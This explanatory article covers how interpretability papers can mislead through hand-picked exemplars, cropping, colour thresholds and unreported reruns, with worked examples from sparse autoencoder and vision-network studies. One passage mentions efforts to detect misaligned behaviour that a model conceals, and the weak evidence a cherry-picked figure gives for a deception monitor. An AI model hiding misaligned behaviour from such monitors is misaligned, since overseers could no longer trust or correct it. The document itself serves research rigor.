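# Cherry-picked and manipulated figures in interpretability research, and how to guard against them

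## How a figure in an interpretability paper can mislead

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, so a developer can build a capable system without knowing how it works inside. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal parts and steps responsible for what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals.

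Interpretability papers present much of their evidence as figures, such as photographs that activate one part of an image network, a passage of text with some words highlighted, a heat map, or a diagram of boxes and arrows. These figures can mislead even when every pixel is accurate, because an author chose which results to show. Cherry-picking means choosing favourable results after seeing them and not telling the reader how they were chosen. Biomedical journals faced a similar problem earlier with photographs of cells and proteins, and biomedicine has since adopted image rules, misconduct investigations and screening software to deal with it.

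### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a single unit in a network. It outputs a number, called its activation, for every input. In a language model, it outputs one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Early work studied neurons one at a time, but Sharkey and colleagues recount that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a pattern or direction across many activations that researchers think represents one concept, such as French text or legal deadlines.

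A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves, which Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe. An encoder turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. With h for the original activations, z for the long list and ĥ for the reconstruction:

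z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that outputs no negative numbers and keeps most entries at zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse. Each position in z is one feature. A person or another language model looks at the inputs on which the feature is active and proposes a label, because training doesn't produce one.

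The random seed is the number that determines a network's random weights at the start of training. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out some behaviour. An exemplar is an example that authors print to represent a neuron, feature, circuit or method. Very often it is a top-activating example, an input from a dataset that activates the neuron or feature most strongly.

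### From raw activations to the printed page

Suppose a team publishes a figure showing four sentences from court filings, with phrases such as "within thirty days" shaded orange. The caption reads "Feature 4,112 detects legal deadlines". The steps used to make such a figure are ordinary.

The model has twelve layers, or successive stages of processing, and the team picks layer 7. It may have had a reason before seeing any results, or it may have picked layer 7 because the features from layers 3 and 10 seemed muddled. The team trains a sparse autoencoder on layer 7 and gets 16,000 features. That is too many to read, so someone scrolls through a few hundred and stops at one that looks clean, feature 4,112. This choice can make the whole method look better than it is, since a reader who sees feature 4,112 is likely to assume that the other features are about as clean.

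Then the team chooses a dataset to search for top-activating examples. If it searches only court filings, a feature that responds to any length of time will look like a feature for legal deadlines, because the filings contain few examples from other contexts, such as a recipe that says "bake for thirty minutes". The team prints four of the twenty strongest examples, which might be the top four or the four that best fit the caption. Trimming each to a dozen words saves space, but it may also remove a second highlighted phrase that has nothing to do with deadlines.

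The colour scale can also mislead. Suppose the feature's activation is 8 on "within thirty days", 3 on "Thursday" and 2 on "the". If the scale runs from white at 0 to deep orange at 8, readers see faint shading on "Thursday" and "the". If the team sets white at 4, that shading disappears and the feature looks perfectly selective. Such a cut-off can be legitimate, because weak activations can make a figure unreadable, but readers need to know its value. Finally, the team may have trained the autoencoder with several seeds and shown only the run in which the deadline feature came out best.

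Circuit diagrams depend on similar decisions. In activation patching, a researcher copies one component's activation from a run on a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, and measures how much this restores the original output. Components with a large effect go into the diagram. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of measure, such as probabilities or the raw scores behind them, can reverse the ranking of the important components. How the researcher corrupts the prompt can also create spurious effects.

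In the invented example, a researcher who can choose among twelve layers, three datasets, four cut-offs and ten seeds can make 1,440 versions of the figure before picking a feature or a sentence.

### Exemplars, cropping and unreported reruns

Most of these decisions mislead in one of three ways. Authors can choose flattering examples. They can crop, which in interpretability includes truncating text, thresholding a heat map and pruning a graph, as well as cutting the edge off a picture. Or they can repeat the work with another seed, prompt set or setting and leave out the less favorable results. A selection can mislead even when the statistics are correct. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of which findings to print as a matter of rigor, separate from whether the methods were sound.

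Reruns are the least visible of the three, and there is good evidence that they matter for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random seed. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. For Pythia 160M, the share was 42%. Some of the features without a counterpart still looked interpretable, so a reader can't tell from a feature's clean appearance whether it would reappear in another run.

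Features were more stable in a larger experiment. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in roughly 75% of the other runs, but many features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The gap between this result and Paulo and Belrose's is smaller than it looks, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule for counting a match and much larger dictionaries, and they found that overlap falls as the number of features grows. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features are not just noise. As a group, they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. Still, a reader who sees a figure of one feature from one seed can't tell whether that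 feature recurs or is an accident of that run.

A figure can mislead because of selective reporting, honest error or deliberate manipulation, and the printed page looks the same in each case. In selective reporting, the printed results are real but unrepresentative, and the reader cannot know this. Honest errors include a mislabelled run, a bug in the plotting code, or a colour scale left over from another figure. Deliberate manipulation means knowingly altering or misrepresenting the evidence, for example by shading a word on which the feature was not active. The categories can overlap, since a person may also select results in order to deceive, and US research-misconduct rules can treat the omission of data as falsification. The entry *Garden of forking paths* in FORRT's open-science glossary also separates questionable practices from unintentional ones that can have the same effect. Rerunning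 the stated procedure does not rule out selective reporting. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a reproducible procedure does not prove that nobody considered and dropped the alternatives.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that for one feature in twenty, the strongest examples happen to fit a simple label that is wrong. A researcher who inspects 100 features should then expect about five that look clean only by chance, which is enough to fill a figure. The researcher can produce this misleading figure without altering anything or even being aware of a bias.

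How much four clean features prove depends on how many features the authors examined. If they drew four at random and printed all four, the probability that all four look clean by luck is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. The table gives the probability of finding at least four by luck in larger searches, assuming the features are independent.

| Number examined | Probability that at least four look clean by chance |
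|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0006% |
| 20 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 24% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 200 | 99% |

The published figure could be identical in all five rows, so a reader who doesn't know the number examined cannot judge it, however carefully they study the examples.

The one-in-twenty rate is invented, and the true rate is hard to know, but two studies suggest that it would be unwise to assume it is low. Both use automated interpretability scores, which typically measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random, so there was no learned computation to find. In many settings the scores were similar to those from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse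 Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) held parts of the autoencoder at random values and got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for full training. These are average scores, so they do not show what proportion of features are clean. The high scores may be partly because even an untrained network passes its input along, and a feature that is active on a single word will look clean whether or not the network has learned anything.

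Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a result. If the scores of ten runs differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the best is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4, a team that reports only its best run would typically report about 76. The expected gain is 0.56 standard deviations for the better of two runs and 2.5 for the best of a hundred. This matters most in comparisons. If a team runs its own method ten times and an equally good rival method once, its best run has a 10 in 11 chance of beating the rival's.

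### Undisclosed flexibility and forking paths

Psychologists worked through this problem some years before interpretability researchers did. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reported a real experiment that appeared to show that listening to a song could make people younger. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a control song. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the song had no effect, was 0.04, below the conventional limit of 0.05.

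Every sentence of the short report was true, but it omitted a third song, many other questions, and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants without setting a stopping point in advance. It mentioned adjusting for the age of each student's father, but not that the p-value without this adjustment was 0.33. Simmons and colleagues called such open decisions researcher degrees of freedom. They simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise and allowed four common choices in the analysis: choosing between outcome measures, adding participants after looking at the data, adjusting for gender, and dropping an experimental condition. Together these raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 60.7%.

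"False-Positive Psychology" argues that researchers facing an ambiguous decision tend to persuade themselves, without malice, that the more publishable answer is the right one. It recommends disclosure, which it admits would not stop wilful deception, but an author who has to list every condition cannot leave one out without writing something false. The paper's 60.7% false-positive rate does not carry over to interpretability, where many figures come with no significance test. If anything, that makes the problem worse, because readers have no nominal error rate to distrust.

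Researchers often defend a result by saying they tried only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why that defence is not sufficient. In what the paper calls fishing, a researcher analyses the data in many ways and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken worried more about researchers who run only one analysis but make choices that depend on the data, so that different data would have led them to a different and equally reasonable analysis.

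The team behind the deadline figure could have opened only one feature, seen it active on "within thirty days" in a contract, named it a legal-deadline feature and searched court filings for more examples. If the first hit had been a recipe, the team would have named it a cooking-time feature and searched cookbooks. The team could truthfully report that it had examined one feature and made one figure, but many different activation patterns would have led to an equally neat figure.

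The time and money needed for human participants limited, to some extent, how often psychologists could rerun an experiment. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, observes that another trial with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies, and that abandoned prompts and models leave no visible trace in a paper. In a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, 2,430 combinations of reasonable choices gave results from strongly positive to strongly negative. These experiments studied agents' behaviour rather than the inside of networks. In interpretability research, retraining a sparse autoencoder costs more than running another prompt, but choosing another feature or moving a colour threshold takes almost no time or money.

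### Safety claims and the case for examples

Misleading figures can do more harm now that interpretability is used in practical safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic now works on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and on finding the causes of incidents, some of which involved attacks on real computer systems. If a developer supports a deception monitor with a figure in which a feature activates on four lies, the figure does not show how often the feature misses a lie or activates on an honest statement. People need to know both rates to decide whether to rely on the monitor. Lan and colleagues argue that without auditing, the people responsible for safety-critical uses cannot certify such findings.

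Papers should still include examples alongside numbers. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn, argues that in a young field nobody yet knows which numbers to trust. It cites their own team's work on one training technique for finding features, where summary statistics looked promising until someone inspected the features. Korznikov and colleagues found that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of sparse autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

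Some findings are convincing even when they are cherry-picked. Olah and Jermyn argue that Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells under a microscope would be convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them, because neither chance nor a flaw in the lens could produce so much structure. Gelman and Loken similarly concede that multiple comparisons matter little where effects are large and measurements precise. But Olah and Jermyn's argument holds only if the structure comes from the thing under study. They give the example of certain saliency maps, images meant to show which parts of a picture a network relies on. These can look detailed, but most of the detail comes from the original picture, so their appearance alone is weak evidence about the network.

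## Hand-picked pictures of what image networks detect

Researchers first argued about hand-picked figures in work on image networks, where a picture can be made for a single neuron. In 2015 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte asked how representative the appealing pictures in publications were. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran an experiment on that question in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Much of the work on both sides of the argument concerns GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

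### Making a feature visualisation and a saliency map

A feature visualisation is an image that a program builds from scratch to activate one part of a network as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain the method and improve on it. The program starts with random noise. For every pixel it works out whether a slight change would raise or lower the activation, and then it nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it. With x for the image, a(x) for the activation and η for a small step size, each round does roughly this:

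x ← x + η ∇a(x)

The gradient ∇a(x) gives how strongly the activation responds to each pixel. The program ran 2,560 rounds for most pictures in the article. Most of the pictures show a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. Later studies usually call a channel a unit.

Without constraints, this procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in particular. To prevent this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees in every round, so that only patterns that survived these changes could grow. Other researchers blur the image as they go, or use a second model trained on real photographs to keep it realistic. Olah and his coauthors warn that with a second model, it may be unclear which parts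 of the picture came from the network under study. The clarity of a visualisation therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of settings.

A single visualisation can also mislead even when the author hasn't selected it. For one unit in a middle layer, the basic procedure gave an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the program had to produce several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and "fur texture" described the unit better. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

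A saliency map starts from a real photograph and one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "dog". In the simplest version, the program calculates how much a small change to each pixel would change that score:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

S is the score and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The program then draws the values of M as a heat map, with the most influential pixels brightest. A saliency map is about one decision on one photograph, whereas a feature visualisation is meant to describe what a unit responds to in general.

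### The opening figure and the rest of the network

*Feature Visualization* opens with a figure of clear, colourful images in order of depth, labelled from edges through textures, patterns and parts to objects. The last layer included is mixed4e, but GoogLeNet has two more blocks of layers after that, 5a and 5b. The appendix describes the pictures from 5a as harder to interpret and those from 5b as "mostly nonsensical collages", and recommends that readers start with 4c. A reader who saw only the opening figure would probably think that the network becomes steadily easier to interpret with depth.

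The article was open about hand-picking pictures. The caption of its opening figure refers readers to an appendix that shows every channel from layer 3a to 5b, and another figure is labeled "hand-picked for interpretability". The first caption doesn't explain how the opening pictures were chosen, but anyone can check the selection against the appendix. Few papers at the time or since have published the whole set from which they drew their examples.

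OpenAI's *Microscope*, released in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020), extended the idea to other networks. It was a public collection of pictures for every neuron in several commonly studied vision models. Each neuron had its own link, so when a paper claimed to have found a car detector, readers could look at that neuron and its neighbours for themselves. Olah and Schubert, who co-wrote the 2017 article, were among the contributors.

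Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, used the collection to criticise the 2017 article. He set random visualisations from a deep layer of another network, Inception-v4, beside the article's cover image. They were much murkier, and Casper, who often works with such images, called them typical. But the comparison mixes several causes, because the two sets come from different networks and different depths, and the method may suit one network better than the other. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, note that researchers had tuned the method's settings mostly on GoogLeNet. The article's own appendix is better evidence for Casper's point, because the network and the method stay the same there and the pictures still deteriorate in the last layers.

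Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) repeat the complaint in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They write that visualisations that haven't been cherry-picked are often abstract and strange-looking, and they list the technique among several that raised hopes and then disappointed.

### Casper's objection to arguing from examples

Casper's wider 2023 critique also covered *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that the connections between features form circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

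Casper did not object to attractive examples, which help readers build intuition, and admitted to having put the most flattering ones in a first figure too. The problem is when a paper rests its argument on a series of hand-picked examples and never tests the method systematically. Researchers who compare methods by their best pictures will also tend to develop methods that do well in the best case, without necessarily improving the average or worst case.

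One of Casper's examples was unit 55 in layer mixed4e, which *Feature Visualization* shows responding to cats, foxes and cars. Casper called this a great hypothesis, but said that a handful of pictures cannot show that the list is complete, and the pattern might not hold on other data, as later happened with a neuron in the language model BERT. The article had also checked its synthetic images against photographs that activated the unit, and Casper asked why researchers should not simply use the photographs.

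Casper worried about how many circuits *Zoom In* could have chosen from. GoogLeNet has about seven thousand units, which already gives more than 24 million pairs, though most pairs have no direct connection. According to Casper, *Zoom In* picked out several circuits and explained them without correcting for testing many hypotheses.

Casper made a similar point about tasks. Papers in this area often explain how a network does one small task, and the ones Casper reviewed did not say why that task was chosen. If a team tries six tasks and reports only the one with the tidiest circuit, readers will overestimate how often the method works. Casper wrote that some results could have come about this way, without claiming that any had, and asked researchers to explain how they select tasks. The tasks also tended to be so simple that a person could guess the solution in advance, an advantage the method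 would not have on harder problems.

Hand-picking weakens some claims in *Zoom In* more than others. The article gives seven arguments that certain units detect curves. It reports tests of the units on artificial curves, and on rotated photographs to see whether the response passed from one unit to the next. A replacement with weights set by hand also largely reproduced the original behaviour. It matters little that these units were chosen because they looked promising, since the later tests could have shown that they don't detect curves. The article concedes that the units might still respond to something else on rare occasions.

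*Zoom In* also says that its authors, after thousands of hours of study, believe the typical neuron, or combination of neurons, is understandable. Casper's objection is stronger here, because a claim about the typical neuron needs a sample and a count, and the article offers neither. It does call its three main claims "deliberately speculative", acknowledges that neurons with several unrelated meanings are a major obstacle, and describes its evidence for similar features across networks as anecdotal.

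Casper also conceded that exploratory work should continue, provided that authors say it is exploratory and it doesn't take up most of the field's effort. Casper thought that later work on curve detectors, led by Cammarata, and a 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues left little doubt about how the parts they studied worked. Casper credited a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues for disabling its proposed circuit and measuring the effect. Casper found the arguments in all the papers under review fairly compelling, and mainly wanted their authors to move on to harder problems and more systematic tests.

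### Asking people to predict a unit's response

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Borowski and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet. They showed each participant nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, and then two new photographs, one from each extreme. The participant had to say which of the two strongly activated the unit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

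In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks worked through 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic feature visualisations and 92% of the time with top-activating photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They also answered faster with the photographs. Without any example images they did little better than chance, so the visualisations helped, but less than the photographs did. A second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them without expertise, gave the same ranking, even when participants saw only one example image instead of nine.

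Borowski and colleagues also tested Kriegeskorte's worry. They had drawn 36 of the 45 units at random and picked the other nine, mostly from the 2017 appendix, because they looked interpretable. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant with either kind of image, and they concluded that hand-picking is a minor issue. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the cherry-picking charge, because a test with nine hand-picked units and ten participants could easily miss a moderate difference. The task also used only the most extreme photographs, which makes almost any unit look easier to understand.

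The same group then tested the claim in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside it. A dog's eyes usually appear with a dog's face, for example, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two matters. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked 323 people recruited online which version would activate the unit more. They sampled the units at random from nine layers.

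Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no example images. Photographs and the other alternatives gave 66% to 67%, so synthetic images had no clear advantage over them. A simple rule that ignored the unit and chose the version in which the main object was still visible scored 63%. The squares were large and all the same size, and a more precise intervention might have revealed a benefit.

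In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues reused the original task with 84 randomly chosen units from each network and more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, accuracy was lower for every network. The researchers also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more than almost everything else in the dataset. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as examples and almost to chance with synthetic images. A figure made of top-activating examples may therefore describe only the last fraction of a percent of a unit's range, and adding more examples from that extreme would not reveal this.

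Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing every unit in GoogLeNet with human participants would cost about $25,000, which helps to explain why studies rely on samples. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with software that measures how similar images look. Its scores agreed well with human accuracy, and the researchers applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models.

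They also used the scores to pick the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from GoogLeNet and a second network, ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 new participants. The software predicted 99% accuracy on the easy units and about 60% on the hard ones, and people came close to both figures. Random units fell in between. Although the nine units that Borowski and colleagues picked may not have been unusual, an author who searched a whole network for clear units could fill a figure with examples that people understand almost perfectly, while their accuracy on other units in the same network is close to chance. To guard against this, an author can run such software on every unit and report where the ones in the figure rank.

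*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a fault in the task itself. It replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to the 50% expected from guessing, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a network of a newer type, apparently because people could still use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. In the earlier study, accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured against the new baselines, ViT-B/32 comes out ahead, because it scored more than 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its own. The high scores in the earlier experiments are probably somewhat inflated too, but this does not overturn the finding that photographs helped more than synthetic images,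 since participants in both conditions saw weakly activating images.

Colin and colleagues designed a task without this shortcut, in which people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. To choose features by a fixed rule, they took one random photograph from each of 559 broad classes and tested the three features that mattered most to the network's answer. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps. On a scale where chance is 50, a conventionally trained network scored 86, and four general-purpose networks scored between 71 and 80.

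Other participants described the features in words, and they were most confident about those of DINOv2, one of the general-purpose networks. Yet DINOv2 scored lowest on the clicking task, and participants agreed least about what its features meant. People can evidently feel that they understand a set of pictures when they don't, and readers of a paper have only that feeling to judge by.

The same result is a reason for caution about newer visualisation methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested one such method on 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models rated the images without knowing which method had made them, and gave the new method the highest scores. Random selection guards against cherry-picking, and blind rating guards against bias towards a particular method. But the raters in that part of the study judged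 how clearly the images conveyed a shared concept, and did not have to predict what the features would respond to.

### Saliency maps from networks with random weights

Olah and Jermyn noted that certain saliency maps get most of their detail from the original picture, a weakness that random sampling cannot expose. If a map highlights the outline of a dog's head, the network may rely on the head, or the method may mostly trace edges and would produce much the same map whatever the network had learned.

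Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network learned in training. They replaced trained weights with random ones, which destroys what the randomised layers had learned, and made the maps again. A map that depends on that learning should change, but some methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Hendrycks and Hiscott take the result to suggest that saliency maps do not capture what a trained model has learned. That is right for the methods that failed the test, but too broad for saliency methods in general, since only some failed.

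Even an honestly chosen gallery of saliency maps cannot show whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. A thousand maps chosen at random might all highlight the dog in the picture, but they would still need to be compared with maps from a network that has learned nothing. The "dead salmon" argument for null controls in brain research rests on the same reasoning. Passing this test does not show that a map is accurate, because a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. The test also does not rule out forgery, since people can deliberately produce visualisations and saliency maps that misrepresent a network.

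Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where Heap and colleagues used random weights to test the scores given to sparse autoencoder features. Saliency maps are still used, sometimes with more care. Colin and colleagues used heat maps to judge whether participants had clicked in the right place. Because they treated these maps as a proxy for the truth, they scored the same clicks again with maps made by a second, independent method, and the six networks ranked broadly the same.

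## Text examples that activate a neuron or feature most strongly

In the experiments on image networks, people predicted a unit's response best after seeing photographs that strongly activated it. The equivalent for a language model is a list of the sentences that activate a neuron or feature most, with the active words highlighted. Researchers often show such lists because anyone can read them. But what readers conclude from a list depends on which texts the researcher searched and how much of the activation range the list covers.

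### Neuron 221 in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, investigated whether single neurons had recognisable meanings in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They first searched questions from the website Quora. The questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests that the neuron detects song titles. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In online novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. All three lists came from the same neuron in the same model, and any one of them would have made a convincing figure.

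To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT: the Quora questions, two different samples of Wikipedia and the novels. BERT's final layer turns a sentence into 768 numbers, one per neuron. With x for those numbers and v for a direction, the sentence's score in that direction is

x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₇₆₈v₇₆₈

For a single neuron, v is 1 at that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else, while a random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions.

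Annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared. Some sets held the ten sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron, some held the top ten for a random direction, and some held ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not which of the three kinds it was.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither saw one | They disagreed |
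|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The samples are small, but the gap between the first two rows and the third is far too large to be due to chance. Top-activating sentences do tend to have something in common, but this doesn't show that the neuron represents it, because an arbitrary mixture of neurons produced patterns just as often. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of about 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

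Even a genuine pattern usually fit only about seven of the ten sentences, so an author with room for four examples could easily print four that fit.

### Why the patterns changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's 768 numbers, so the four datasets occupy different regions of the space. There is therefore little reason to expect the Quora questions that lie furthest in some direction to resemble the sentences from novels that lie furthest in that direction.

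This explains why the patterns differ. The paper suggests that patterns appear at all because BERT places similar sentences near each other. Suppose that questions about songs form one cluster and questions about mathematics another. Whatever direction a researcher picks, some cluster will lie furthest along it and supply most of the top ten sentences. If that is the song cluster, the researcher will see a clear theme even though the direction as a whole has no particular connection with songs. In a test of this idea, the top sentences for directions that annotators found meaningful were more like close neighbours than those for directions they found meaningless. The difference was statistically clear, but the measure of overlap was low for both groups (0.026 against 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1), so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

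The third cause is the annotators. One found about 0.6 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, which suggests that some of the patterns came more from the annotator than from the sentences.

A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top activations for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations in that dataset. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

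BERT may still have meaningful directions. The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Most of these patterns were therefore local to one kind of text, and a reader can't tell from one dataset's top sentences whether a pattern is general.

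The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets. Pooling them into one search would be less helpful. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in one dataset with its top ten in another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, a pooled search would have returned ten sentences from one dataset and hidden the pattern in the other.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

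The field's best-known example is a sparse autoencoder feature that was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found it in the largest of three sparse autoencoders trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. That autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

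The paper prints passages from the top 20 for each feature and links to a larger random sample. It says that the researchers picked the first four features, including the bridge, for their straightforward meanings, and that these features are not representative. To support broader claims, the researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret on average. They drew their text examples from two large and varied collections, which partly guards against the problem with neuron 221. However, neither collection contained the kind of dialogue Claude was trained to have with users.

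The paper also went beyond the top 20 and tested what it calls specificity, which is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. (Statisticians would call this precision.) The team took roughly 1,000 activations of each feature and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, score the text around each one from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the label was irrelevant to the whole passage, a 3 meant that it cleanly described the highlighted text, and the scores in between were for looser connections.

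Strong activations of the bridge feature all matched the label well. Weaker activations occurred on text about other bridges, tourist attractions and San Francisco landmarks, and the scores fell as the activation fell. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The model might use a weak activation to represent low confidence, or the feature might respond more weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activation.

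### The criticism and the replies

A critique posted online soon afterwards, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the paper's own chart of these scores to object to the feature's name. Strong activations are rare, and the critic pointed out that Claude 3 Opus judged the bridge irrelevant to a typical passage where the feature is active. The critic estimated by eye from the chart that under 10% of activations deserve the label, and compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid".

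The critic does not dispute the paper's data. The paper describes what the feature does when it is very active, and the critic describes what it does most of the time. The difference matters most for practical uses. If a developer shut down a model whenever a "code error" feature became active, the many weak activations on other text would cause constant false alarms. Requiring a stronger activation would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

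Templeton and colleagues had already argued that weak activations matter less because the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also observed that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse. One commenter on the critique agreed that nobody should interpret a feature from its maximum alone, but argued that strength still matters because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The commenter suggested weighting each activation by its strength before calculating what share fits the label, but added that weak activations have some effect and that other parts of the model may use them for a different purpose.

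The paper's appendix gives indirect evidence on this. On two prompts, the strength of a feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much the output changed when the researchers removed the feature. This comparison between different features doesn't show whether strong activations of the bridge feature matter more than its weak ones, but it is a reason not to treat activation as a simple measure of importance.

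In the paper's most famous demonstration, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can cause the model to write about the bridge, and it is stronger than any list of examples, which shows only what occurs alongside the activation. But it doesn't answer the critic's question either, because the critic asked about the level at which the feature is usually active, and the researchers tested it at a level it never reaches on its own.

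The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" therefore fits the feature's strongest activations but describes the rest poorly. The authors deserve credit for publishing the whole distribution as well as the best examples, which let readers find this out.

### Sampling from the whole range of activation

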